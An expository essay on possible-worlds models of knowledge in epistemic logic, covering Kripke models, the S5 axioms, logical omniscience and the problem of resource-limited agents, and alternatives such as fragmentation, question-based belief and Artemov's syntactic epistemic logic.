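# Possible-worlds models of knowledge, why they do not fit resource-limited agents, and the alternatives

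## How possible-worlds models represent what an agent knows

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its standard model represents an agent's information by the possibilities it leaves open. The more an agent knows, the fewer possibilities remain, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. The modern subject began with G. H. von Wright's work of 1951. Jaakko Hintikka interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and Saul Kripke's work on necessity and possibility in the same period supplied the mathematical models now called Kripke models. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use these models.

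The agent in these models reasons without limits, but people and computer programs have finite memory, time and computing power. Logicians have argued since 1962 about how far the standard model can describe such resource-limited agents.

### Two face-down cards

The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* uses a small example to show how an agent gains information. Two cards from a deck of red and black cards lie face down in front of Ava. Only their colours matter, so there are four possible worlds: red-red, red-black, black-red and black-black. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. To be complete, it only has to settle every question that can be expressed in the model's language, so these worlds can leave out facts such as the weather.

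Before Ava looks, her information fits all four worlds. She turns over the first card and it is red. Two worlds survive, red-red and red-black, and to find out what she knows one checks a statement in both:

- "The first card is red" is true in both, so she knows it.
- "The second card is red" is true in one and false in the other, so she does not know whether it is.
- "At least one card is red" is true in both, so she knows this too, although nobody told her and she may never have put it to herself.

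The list of surviving worlds covers only the case in which the first card is red. If it had been black, the other two worlds would have survived. To represent both cases, the model uses an accessibility relation. World v is accessible from world w when v is compatible with the information the agent has in w. After Ava turns the first card, red-red and red-black are each accessible from themselves and from each other. The same is true of the two worlds with a black first card, and no world in either pair is accessible from the other pair. The relation also determines what Ava knows about her own knowledge. In both surviving worlds she doesn't know the second card's colour, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

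Now suppose Ben watches from across the table and sees Ava look at the first card but cannot see its face. For Ben, all four worlds remain accessible from each other. Ava knows the first card's colour in each of them, so Ben knows that she knows it, without knowing it himself. The model has to keep the worlds Ava has excluded because Ben has not excluded them. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) make the same point in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the standard computer-science text, with a three-card game in which one player must reason about deals that only the other player considers possible.

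### The rule for K and the S5 axioms

A Kripke model has three parts: a non-empty set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R on W for each agent, and a valuation V that lists which basic facts are true at each world. "Not", "and" and "or" work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. Knowledge gets its own rule:

K(p) is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world v that is accessible from w.

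An agent considers p possible when she does not know that p is false, in symbols ¬K(¬p).

Computer scientists and economists usually also assume that R is an equivalence relation. This means that every world is accessible from itself (R is reflexive), access runs both ways (R is symmetric), and if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w (R is transitive). They take two worlds to be related when the agent has the same information in both. An equivalence relation divides W into separate cells, as it did with Ava's two pairs, and economists who follow Robert Aumann write the same model as a partition. The resulting logic is called S5.

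| Principle | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (K(p) → K(q)) | An agent who knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q | None |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, so is K(p) | The agent knows every logical truth | None |
| Truth (T) | K(p) → p | What the agent knows is true | Reflexive |
| Positive introspection (4) | K(p) → K(K(p)) | The agent knows what she knows | Transitive |
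| Negative introspection (5) | ¬K(p) → K(¬K(p)) | The agent knows what she does not know | Symmetric and transitive together suffice |

It takes only a few steps to check that a principle follows from its condition. In the last row, for example, if Ava does not know p at w, then p is false at some world u accessible from w. For any world v accessible from w, w is also accessible from v, and so is u, so she does not know p at v either. Since she does not know p at any world accessible from w, the rule for K implies that at w she knows that she does not know p.

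Philosophers dispute the two introspection principles. One argument against positive introspection assumes that a person knows p only if p also holds in all relevantly similar situations. Similarity is not transitive, since a world can resemble a second world, and the second a third, while the first and third differ a good deal. So p may hold in every world similar to the actual one but fail in a world similar to one of those, and then the person may know p without knowing that she knows it. Negative introspection has even less support, mainly because of false belief. Somebody who wrongly believes p does not know p, but will normally think that she does. According to the textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic*, philosophers reject the principle almost universally. Computer scientists have kept it because it suits some of their systems. For example, a program with a finite database of reliable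 entries can scan the database and find that an entry is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the principle presupposes a complete overview of all the possible worlds and of one's own information. If agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, as Samet showed for economic models, their information no longer forms a partition.

These disputes are secondary for a resource-limited agent. Dropping a condition on R removes the matching principle, but distribution and necessitation, in the first two rows of the table, don't depend on any such condition. Fagin and colleagues therefore regard them as following from the possible-worlds approach itself.

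### Credences instead of yes or no

Knowledge in this sense is all or nothing. To represent degrees of belief, one gives each world a credence, a number from 0 to 1, with all the credences adding up to 1. A statement's credence is the sum of the credences of the worlds where it is true. If Ava's two cards come from an ordinary shuffled pack of 52, red-red and black-black each get a credence of 25/102 and the two mixed worlds each get 26/102, because removing a card of one colour makes the next card slightly more likely to be the other colour.

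New evidence changes the credences by Bayes' rule:

P(w | E) = P(E | w) × P(w) / P(E)

Here E is the evidence and P(E | w) is the probability of the evidence if w is the true world. When Ava sees a red first card, that probability is 1 in two of the worlds and 0 in the other two, so her credence in the latter two drops to 0. She divides her credences in the remaining worlds by P(E) = 51/102, which gives 25/51 for red-red and 26/51 for red-black. In Bayes' rule, this rescaling plays the role that deleting arrows played in the accessibility relation.

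### Why the agent knows every consequence

Suppose that q follows logically from p, and that an agent knows p at world w.

1. By the rule for K, p is true at every world accessible from w.
2. Worlds are complete and consistent, so any world where p is true is a world where q is true.
3. Hence q is true at every world accessible from w.
4. By the rule for K, the agent knows q.

The argument holds however hard it is to see that q follows from p. It also works with several premises, and with no premises it shows that the agent knows every logical truth. Logicians call this property logical omniscience. The probabilistic version has a similar property. If q follows from p, every p-world is a q-world, so the agent's credence in q cannot be lower than its credence in p, and every logical truth gets credence 1.

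Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start. In a 1962 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that even if q follows from p, this alone does not let us infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p", because the person may fail to see the connection.

Even if we assume only that agents know the *obvious* consequences of what they know, it follows that they know the remote ones too. Let an obvious consequence be one that takes a single step of inference. Once the agent has taken that step, she knows its conclusion, so she can take the next obvious step too, and a proof a million lines long consists entirely of such steps. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* concludes that K stands for implicit knowledge, meaning whatever the agent's information settles, whether or not she has worked it out. Defenders of the idealization build on that reading, but implicit knowledge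 may not be enough when the agent has to act. Fagin and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which children must deduce whether their own foreheads are muddy, and observe that a child whose information settles the matter still cannot answer the question until she has computed the answer.

### How many worlds there are

Two questions about Ava's cards gave four worlds. A third independent yes/no question, such as whether the deck is missing a card, splits each world in two and gives eight. In general, n yes/no questions give 2ⁿ worlds if every combination of answers is consistent. Ten such questions give 1,024 worlds, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

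In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) compares that last figure with estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe, which range from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵, and credits the basic observation to Gilbert Harman (1986). An agent that stored one credence for each world would need at least a hundred thousand times as many numbers as there are particles. Even a simple problem can involve 300 questions. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, some of them greasy, and a button for each block that sends a robot arm to remove it. Each removed block earns money, each push costs a little, and the arm usually drops greasy blocks. Most people Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to push every button once. Most of the planning programs Pollock surveyed in 2006 could not even encode the problem.

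The count applies to an explicit list of worlds, though agents can store information in other ways. The single line "The first card is red" picks out half the worlds of any model. Bayesian networks store only the probabilities that do not follow from assumptions of statistical independence, which can make the table much smaller when most questions have little to do with each other. But an agent that stores a short description instead of the list has to work out what the description implies, and the rule for K treats those implications as already known.

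With several agents, a model may need more than 2ⁿ worlds. Suppose there is one basic fact, p, and Ava and Ben both know it, but Ben does not know that Ava knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a model of this needs three worlds, two of which agree about p and differ only in what Ava knows. No finite number of worlds is enough to model every statement about what agents know of each other's knowledge.

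### Three separate demands

*Unawareness of Theorems*, a paper in economic theory, describes a common assumption in economics that agents understand how the model works, know all the relevant theorems and miss no dimension of their problem. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

In a possible-worlds model, the agent is **logically omniscient**, meaning it knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. This requirement concerns what the agent infers from its information, however much or little it has. A student who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, but doesn't know some theorem that nobody has yet proved is not logically omniscient.

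A Kripke model cannot describe a student who knows a set of axioms but not a theorem that follows from them. Artemov (2016) points out in *Knowing the Model* that representing this ignorance would require an accessible world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, and no consistent world is like that.

**Realizability** requires that the agent's model class, the fixed set of worlds or hypotheses from which it builds its epistemic state, include the true world or a hypothesis that matches it exactly. S5 guarantees this because reflexivity keeps the true world among those the agent has not ruled out. Ava does not meet this requirement if her second card turns out to be a green joker.

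There are reasons to expect gaps like the joker even when the modeller is careful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent that is part of its environment would have to model itself to model the environment in full detail, and the self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this limit in a setting where an environment always has more capacity than any agent it contains. Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI, a theoretical learner that no computer could run, has a model class that covers a very broad range of computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside that range, so guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply.

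Possible-worlds models assume that the agent knows the model that describes it, including its worlds and relations. With several agents, the model must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This assumption fails if Ben was out of the room and doesn't know whether Ava looked at her card.

The requirement that the agent know the model is the easiest to overlook, because it is not among the axioms. Artemov argues for it from a gap in the usual definitions. Suppose a model has a single world, where p is true and the agent does not know p, and a world counts as accessible when everything the agent knows is true there. The world is then accessible from itself, so p is true at every accessible world, and by the rule for K the agent knows p, which contradicts the assumption. Artemov answers that this step is justified only if the agent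 knows the model and can therefore see that p holds throughout it. In a later example, Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, considers a coin that Alice can see and Bob cannot. In the two-world model that students normally draw, Bob knows that Alice knows how the coin landed, although the story does not include this. Artemov then proves which stories a single model can capture exactly.

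Aumann argued in 1989 that common knowledge of the model needs no separate assumption if the worlds are all the maximal consistent sets of sentences, because each world then specifies what everyone knows. *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999) found many other partitions of the same worlds that fit the same sentences equally well, and concluded that common knowledge of any one of them is a substantive assumption. A modeller can add worlds in which Ava never looked at her card, but the rule for K then treats Ben as knowing the enlarged model.

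These failures need different remedies. More computing time might help the student find the proof. It would not help Ava, because none of her possible worlds contains a green card. Ben needs someone to tell him what happened while he was out.

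## The case for keeping possible worlds

Many logicians accept these complaints but still use possible worlds. Most of their defences concern logical omniscience, and the oldest depends on what the operator K is meant to describe.

### Information an agent carries

Hintikka mentioned in 1962 that K could stand for what follows from a person's knowledge rather than for the knowledge itself. He did not favour this reading, as Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) note in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*. Levesque adopted it in 1984, using K for implicit belief and arguing that explicit beliefs, the ones an agent actually holds, need a separate logic. Omniscience is not a defect in a logic of implicit belief, because implicit belief is meant to include everything that follows from what the agent believes.

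Computer scientists have the clearest use for this reading. In the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, an observer ascribes knowledge to the processors in a network by considering every way the whole system could run. A processor knows p if p holds at every point, in every run, where the processor has the same local state (roughly, the contents of its memory). Suppose processor A keeps sending a message to processor B until it receives an acknowledgement, which B sends only after receiving the message. At every point where A holds an acknowledgement, B has the message, so A knows that B has it. A hasn't deduced anything, and its memory need not contain any sentence about B. Saying that A "knows" describes how A's memory is correlated with the rest of the system, and a designer can use that description to check that A never stops sending too early.

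A's inability to derive all the consequences of its information is no objection here, because the designer derives them. But this reading covers less than people usually want from a theory of knowledge. Klassen and colleagues want to know which conclusions are available to a machine when it acts, and for that purpose K includes far too many.

### Omniscience as a frictionless plane

Omniscience might be a simplification like the frictionless plane in physics. No such plane exists, but calculating how a block slides down one isolates the effect of gravity and gives a nearly right answer for a very smooth plane. Friction can be added later. Similarly, ignoring the effort of reasoning isolates the effect of an agent's information. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* take the general view that models should pick out robust patterns and should not be expected to get every detail right.

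This defence has a good answer to the complaint that nobody could carry out the calculations. The standard theory of rational choice ranks acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by the agent's credences. The theory specifies which act is best but leaves open how the agent finds it. *Bounded Rationality* borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A player can catch a flying ball by running so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range, which leads the player to where the ball comes down without computing its path. Habits and plans work similarly. If calculating takes time or effort, picking one of the available acts is usually better, by the theory's own standard, than calculating which is best.

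Such shortcuts do not help when the agent's difficulty is itself logical. The same notes give the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone can say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic that most adults know. A logically omniscient agent who wanted the money would give the answer at once, but hardly any real person could work it out in time.

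Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a case in which idealizing agents as logically omniscient leads to bad advice as well as a bad prediction. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously permissible for him to look, but the standard theory implies that looking would be irrational, because an omniscient Watson would already be certain of the answer and even the tiny effort would be wasted. A physicist who ignores friction can still predict roughly how a block will move. But a theory that ignores the difficulty of logic is no use for evaluating Watson's choice, because he has a reason to look at the note only because logic is hard.

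Stalnaker, the best-known defender of possible worlds as an account of belief, concedes much of this. In a 1991 passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, he calls computation "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". He also finds it hard to see what purpose a logic of knowledge would serve if it could harmlessly ignore activities so central to rationality.

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Ngo argues that the idealized version of a process can be a different type of thing from the process itself. Ngo's example is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years. But studying it would teach us little about thinking, because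 it only looks things up. Ngo sees the same problem in a Solomonoff inductor, a theoretical predictor whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. It simulates every way the universe could go and compares the results with the evidence. People don't reason this way, and Ngo does not expect to learn much about reasoning from an operation that gives the same answers only in the infinite limit.

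Ngo adds that the ideal is a poor guide to reasoning. Ideal Bayesian reasoners never change their minds by reconsidering old evidence, because they drew every conclusion from it when it arrived. They consider every sceptical hypothesis, and they gain nothing by committing to predictions in advance. A person who imitated them in any of these ways would probably reason worse.

One commenter compared the ideal to the Carnot engine, the abstract description of a maximally efficient heat engine. A good engine designer should know its equations, even though writing them on the casing will not improve a car. Another commenter had used the ideal to repair a company's spelling checker. Its code combined prior probabilities with evidence roughly as in Bayes' rule, but used different values for two exponents that should have matched. Earlier engineers had fitted the exponents to data, and the test data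 overlapped with the training data. Once the overlap was removed, the program worked better with equal exponents.

I would not dismiss the spelling checker.

The engineer found the fault by asking what a correct calculation would look like, which the ideal specified. But that program already had the form of a Bayesian calculation, whereas for Watson the ideal implies only that he should have known the solution all along.

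### Belief as a disposition to act

Stalnaker's reason for keeping possible worlds, given in *Inquiry* (1984), does not depend on idealization. It starts from the view that to believe p is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. Whether an act succeeds depends on what the world is like, not on how anyone describes it, so the natural content for a belief is a set of worlds.

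Even critics of the possible-worlds view see its attractions. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal describe a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. It is fair to say the driver believes the moose is larger than a golf ball without ever having considered it, and the view can explain this. It also explains why beliefs change together. Someone who learns that the keys are on the table usually stops believing they are in a pocket, without reasoning separately about the pocket.

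Elga and Rayo point out a difficulty for theorists who assign credences to sentences instead of sets of worlds and let equivalent sentences have different credences. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of the left hand. This option can be described as "use second finger from left" or "use fourth finger from right", and the two descriptions may have different expected utilities. The theorist then needs a reason to prefer one description. Sets of worlds avoid this problem because both descriptions pick out the same set.

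But the link between belief and action brings omniscience back, as *Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) shows. Say that one option q-dominates another if it has a better outcome in every world where q is true. On the classical view, a person who believes q avoids q-dominated options. Now suppose that Mandy believes p, and p entails q. Every world where p is true is then a world where q is true, so any q-dominated option is also p-dominated. Mandy therefore avoids q-dominated options, just as a person who believes q would.

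1. Take any option b that another option a q-dominates, so that a does better than b in every q-world.
2. Every p-world is a q-world, so a also does better than b in every p-world.
3. Mandy believes p, so she avoids b.

Mandy therefore behaves in every respect as if she believed q. Dropping the rule that people believe the logical consequences of their beliefs does not change the predictions about her behaviour. Hoek concludes that any account of why deduction is useful must change the link between belief and action.

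Stalnaker's explanation of failed deductions begins with ignorance about language. A logical truth holds in every world, so as a set of worlds it rules nothing out, and everybody trivially believes it. But a person can fail to know that a particular sentence expresses this trivial proposition. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* illustrates the idea with temperature. Somebody walking around in a T-shirt may say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while being sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius. These are the same temperature, but the speaker is unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works, which is a contingent fact about a convention.

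This works well for unfamiliar words, but Schwarz thinks the hard cases are different. Schwarz once explained to a ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. Each step used only facts about numbers and words that she already knew. Chess provides an example that doesn't involve words. A weak player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend then goes through the replies one at a time, and the player learns nothing new from any of them, having already known how every piece moves and where it stood. According to Schwarz, the player had the information but had not put it together.

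### Dividing the belief state

A defender of possible worlds can account for inconsistent beliefs by giving each person several sets of worlds instead of one. David Lewis proposed this in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), using his own beliefs about Princeton as an example. He had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs. If a single set of worlds represented them, it would be empty, and the model would count Lewis as believing everything. Lewis argued that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided his actions in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were roughly parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs,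 so each was consistent.

Stalnaker used the same idea in 1984 to explain failures of deduction. Somebody can believe p in one fragment and "if p then q" in another, and q need not follow in either. Deduction is then useful because it brings separate fragments together.

Elga and Rayo turn this into a theory of choice. Consider two people with the same crossword clue, a six-letter English word ending in M-T. Both know how to spell "dreamt". One fills in the letters straight away and the other stares at the page. Elga and Rayo describe the second solver with an access table, which gives a separate probability function for each condition in which she might have to choose:

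| Condition | Her probability that "dreamt" is an English word with the spelling D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

In each condition, she should maximize expected utility using the function for that condition. So writing the answer is reasonable in the first condition, and leaving the squares blank is reasonable in the second. An agent with only one row is the ordinary agent of decision theory. In related work, Elga and Rayo compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries by number. Each book makes the same information accessible for a different task.

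The table also allows for learning by thought alone. Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

It is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first. His probability function ranges over possible worlds, and in some of these people use "and", "or" and "not" differently, so it can leave open whether the sentence is true. This is Stalnaker's ignorance about sentences again. Watson then attends to one part at a time:

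1. He looks at "S & ¬W" and takes in that it is true exactly when both of its parts are.
2. He sees that "(S & ¬W) ∨ S" is true exactly when S is.
3. Continuing in this way, he finds that "(S & W) ∨ W" is true exactly when W is.
4. The remaining part rules out S and W together, so the whole sentence cannot be true.

At each step, every row of the table is updated on the new fact about how the words work. By the end, each row gives the sentence probability 0, so Watson declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat choosing what to think about next like any other choice, made by maximizing expected utility. Their theory also gives the sensible answer about the bomb, because Watson has a reason to look at the note if he is unsure which sentence states the solution.

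Mathematical mistakes are a problem for this account. Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic turned out to be inconsistent, believed that every concept has an extension, roughly a set of the things that fall under it. That belief is false in every possible world, and it is about sets, not about words. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief corresponds to a pattern of dispositions across the whole table, so no single row has to contain it. For mathematics, these are mostly dispositions to assert and use certain sentences. The reply is consistent, but it gives up part of what made Stalnaker's account attractive, because the content of Frege's belief is no longer a set of worlds that guides his actions.

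Ordinary beliefs raise a similar problem. If believing p meant giving it high probability in some row, the struggling solver would believe both that "dreamt" has its normal spelling and that it doesn't. If believing p meant giving it high probability in every row, she wouldn't believe that "dreamt" has its normal spelling, though she plainly does. Elga and Rayo therefore ascribe a set of beliefs to a person when those beliefs predict roughly the same behaviour as the table does.

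Kipper and colleagues object that each row is still an ordinary probability function, so the information in any one condition includes all its consequences. Elga and Rayo can answer that this omniscience concerns the world and not sentences, as with Watson's bet, but that answer does not help with chess. In a 2004 exchange on Schwarz's blog, one contributor points out that the rules and the position of the pieces together entail which move is better. If fragmentation alone explained a bad move, the player must have failed to combine the rules with the position. But players blunder even when they look at the board with the rules in mind. Schwarz adds in a more recent post that people can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, which is hard to explain by a fixed division into fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from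 a rival account, in which thinkers are limited by how they process representations, and the chess cases seem to fit the rival better.

A theorist could keep adding rows until the table matched every blunder, but then it would merely list what the person does. Hoek makes this point with the example of Mary, who eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy. Her belief is a good explanation only if it reliably affects what she eats. If it operates only in conditions that the theorist specifies separately, the belief by itself predicts very little. Elga and Rayo accept that the conditions must be fine enough to capture rational behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically. They expect the details for ordinary people to be too messy for a concise mathematical rule.

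### Beliefs as answers to questions

Seth Yalcin and Hoek try to supply a rule by tying each belief to a question. They model a question as a partition of the possible worlds, with one cell for each complete answer. "Is it raining?" has two cells, and worlds that differ only in other ways share a cell. An agent working on that question has two possibilities to consider, however many worlds there are. As Murillo Vargas argues in *SSPP 2025*, computing over a question's cells instead of all of logical space greatly reduces the information to process.

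Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, explains Yalcin's 2018 version with an example of Stalnaker's. An absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. If his belief is a single set of worlds in which the butler acted alone, he also believes that the chauffeur didn't do it. For Yalcin, the detective has an answer to a question with two cells, "the butler" and "not the butler", but no answer to the question with the cells "the butler", "the chauffeur" and "neither". If he considered the second question, he might change his mind about the butler. Yalcin sees deduction as mostly a matter of increasing the resolution until both the premises and the conclusion are visible.

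Stalnaker considered a question-based model in 1991 and rejected it. It seemed to suit expert systems and people who staff information booths, since their job is to answer questions, but he could not see how to extend it to rational action in general. Hoek replies that every choice raises a question. Decision theorists write a choice as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world that affects the outcome. The columns form a partition, which is how the model represents a question. In Hoek's version of the "dreamt" puzzle, Tom cannot tell a sphinx which English word ends in M-T, but that night he spells "dreamt" correctly in a letter. The columns for the letter are the possible spellings of "dreamt", a question Tom can answer, while those for the sphinx are the possible lists of words ending in M-T, a question he cannot. Elga and Rayo had to specify the conditions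 in which a solver can use the spelling, whereas Hoek derives them from the structure of the choice.

Hoek's main example of a failed deduction comes from behavioural economics. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick reported in 2002 that one group of Arizona students gave a median estimate of 200 murders a year for Detroit, while another group gave a median of 100 for all of Michigan, which includes Detroit. Hoek imagines a student, Mandy, who guesses about 150 for Michigan and then, when somebody mentions Detroit, remembers that the city alone had over 200.

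1. The Detroit question groups worlds by the number of murders in Detroit. Mandy's answer rules out every cell with 200 or fewer.
2. The Michigan question groups worlds by the number for the state. Mandy's answer leaves 150 open.
3. Neither number determines the other, so neither question is part of the other, and Hoek's rules do not carry the information across.
4. When Mandy hears "Detroit", she takes up the combined question. Its cells are pairs of numbers, and no cell has a lower number for Michigan than for Detroit.
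5. Her answer about Detroit leaves only pairs in which both numbers are above 200, so she now has a better answer about Michigan.

Mandy has not ruled out any world that her beliefs left open before. But she can now use what she knew about Detroit in any choice that depends on Michigan's murder count, such as a bet. If somebody had instead told her that Michigan had 120 murders, she might have believed it without noticing that it conflicted with what she knew about Detroit.

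Hoek keeps two weaker rules and derives both from the revised link between belief and action. Under the first, people believe every part of what they believe, so anyone with an answer to "What is the date?" has an answer to "What month is it?". Under the second, a person's answer to part of a question carries over to their answer to the whole question.

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that these rules are still too strong. Chip knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" also answers "Is the code prime?", so the second question is part of the first. By Hoek's first rule, Chip must then believe that his code is prime, and also that it is the 28th prime. Hoek could deny that Chip really has an answer to "What is the code?", but then hardly anyone would have beliefs about dates or phone numbers either. It doesn't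 help to say that Chip is ignorant about words, since he may understand "prime" and be wondering whether his code is prime.

The second rule causes trouble in an example that Hoek uses to motivate the theory. Juliet recognizes Romeo's phone number on a smudged note by its last four digits, 6300. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and cannot remember the rest. Hoek explains that she faces a different question in the booth. But there she seems to have a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", that it starts with 212-529. She also has an answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", which is part of that question. The second rule combines the two answers, so Juliet should be able to dial the whole number.

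Chess is again the hardest case. Yalcin explains logical ignorance by the effort of drawing fine distinctions, and measures that effort by the number of yes/no distinctions needed to tell a question's possible answers apart. Kipper and colleagues calculate that "What is the position on the board?" needs about 133 of them, while "Is there a forced checkmate?" needs one. Yet any competent player can answer the first question by looking, and may fail to answer the second after an hour. The player may know a procedure that would settle it but not have enough time to run it. Kipper and colleagues conclude that an account of belief has to include the algorithm an agent uses and the time available to run it.

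## Describing a situation by sentences instead of one model

Fragments, questions and algorithms all concern how an agent uses its information. Sergei Artemov's objection to the standard account concerns an earlier step, in which a modeller turns a story into a Kripke model. In his coin example, the coin lands heads up. The students' model has two worlds, heads and tails, and Alice can tell them apart but Bob cannot.

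In both worlds Alice knows how the coin landed and Bob does not. So Bob's knowledge that Alice knows how it landed is not the model's only addition to the story. It also makes these statements true at the heads world:

- Alice knows that Bob does not know the coin landed heads.
- Bob knows that Alice knows that he does not know, and so on to any depth.

None of these follows from the story. Bob may suspect that Alice was looking at her phone. A more careful student could allow for this by adding two worlds, one heads and one tails, in which Alice did not look at the coin. Bob cannot tell any of the four worlds apart, and Alice cannot tell the two new ones apart. Everything in the story is still true at the original heads world, but the larger model also adds assumptions that the story does not support.

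| Statement | Two-world model | Four-world model | The story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice knows the coin landed heads | True | True | Follows |
| Bob does not know the coin landed heads | True | True | Follows |
| Bob knows that Alice knows how it landed | True | False | Left open |
| Alice knows that Bob does not know it landed heads | True | True | Left open |

Redrawing the model again would not help, because every statement is either true or false at the world that represents the actual situation.

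### Which descriptions have an exact model

Artemov proposes treating a set of sentences, Γ, as the official description of the situation and accepting only what follows from it. A sentence F follows from Γ if one can derive F from Γ and the theorems of S5 by ordinary propositional reasoning. Necessitation applies to the theorems but not to conclusions that depend on Γ. Otherwise "the coin landed heads" would yield "Bob knows that the coin landed heads", which contradicts the story.

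This approach still uses models. By the completeness theorem for S5, F follows from Γ exactly when F is true in every model of Γ. A model of Γ here is a Kripke model with a chosen world at which every sentence in Γ is true. The mistake is to pick one of these models and treat everything true in it as following from Γ.

Sometimes one model is enough to describe a situation. A model is exact if the sentences true at its chosen world are precisely those that follow from Γ. Artemov proves that a consistent Γ has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete, meaning that for every sentence F in the language, either F or ¬F follows from Γ.

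One half of the proof is short:

1. Suppose Γ has an exact model with chosen world u, and take any sentence F.
2. Either F or ¬F is true at u.
3. Because the model is exact, whichever of them is true at u follows from Γ. So Γ settles F.

The proof of the converse uses the canonical model. Its worlds are all the maximal consistent sets of sentences, meaning consistent sets that become inconsistent if any other sentence is added. World v is accessible from w when everything the agent knows at w is true at v.

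1. Suppose Γ is consistent and settles every sentence. Collect everything that follows from Γ.
2. This collection is consistent and contains F or ¬F for every F, so it is one of the canonical model's worlds.
3. In the canonical model, a sentence is true at a world if and only if it belongs to that world. Logicians call this the Truth Lemma.
4. So the sentences true at this world are exactly those that follow from Γ.

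The only difficult case of the Truth Lemma is the one for K. Suppose K(F) is not in w. Then ¬F must be consistent with everything the agent knows at w, since otherwise F would follow from what she knows and she would know F too. So some accessible world contains ¬F.

Very simple descriptions can fail the test. Suppose there are two agents and one basic fact, m. In a language without K, the single sentence "m" settles every question. Once the language includes K, "m" leaves open whether anybody knows it. "Both agents know m" leaves open whether either knows that the other knows. If m is common knowledge, the description is complete. Artemov concludes that most descriptions have no exact model. The theorem does not establish how many descriptions lack one, so this is a judgement about the descriptions people give in practice. It is plausible, because those descriptions usually stop after a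 level or two of who knows what about whom.

### True at every accessible world but unknown

In 2016, Artemov approached the problem by changing what counts as a model. He defines an epistemic model as any non-empty set of worlds, each of which is a maximal consistent set of sentences. The sentences in a world about what the agents know determine which worlds are accessible from it, as in the canonical model. This guarantees half of the rule for K: if K(F) belongs to w, F is true at every world accessible from w. The other half, that K(F) belongs to w whenever F is true at every world accessible from w, can fail. Artemov calls an epistemic model fully explanatory if this half also holds. The fully explanatory models are exactly the Kripke models.

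With one agent and one basic fact, p, there are only four possible worlds:

| World | What is true there | Accessible worlds, if all four are present |
|---|---|---|
| A | p is true and the agent knows it | A |
| B | p is true and the agent does not know it | B and C |
| C | p is false and the agent does not know it | B and C |
| D | p is false and the agent knows it | D |

These four worlds have fifteen non-empty subsets, and each is an epistemic model. Seven are Kripke models. The other eight contain exactly one of B and C. One of these is {A, B}, the set of all worlds where p is true, which is the natural choice for someone who describes the situation only as "p". In this set, only B is accessible from B, and p is true at B, but the agent there does not know p.

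World B on its own is the one-world example Artemov used to argue that the rule for K assumes knowledge of the model. An agent who knows the model also knows whatever is true at every accessible world, so Artemov describes the fully explanatory property as a propositional form of common knowledge of the model. More generally, the set of all worlds compatible with Γ is a Kripke model if and only if Γ implies that each of its own sentences is common knowledge.

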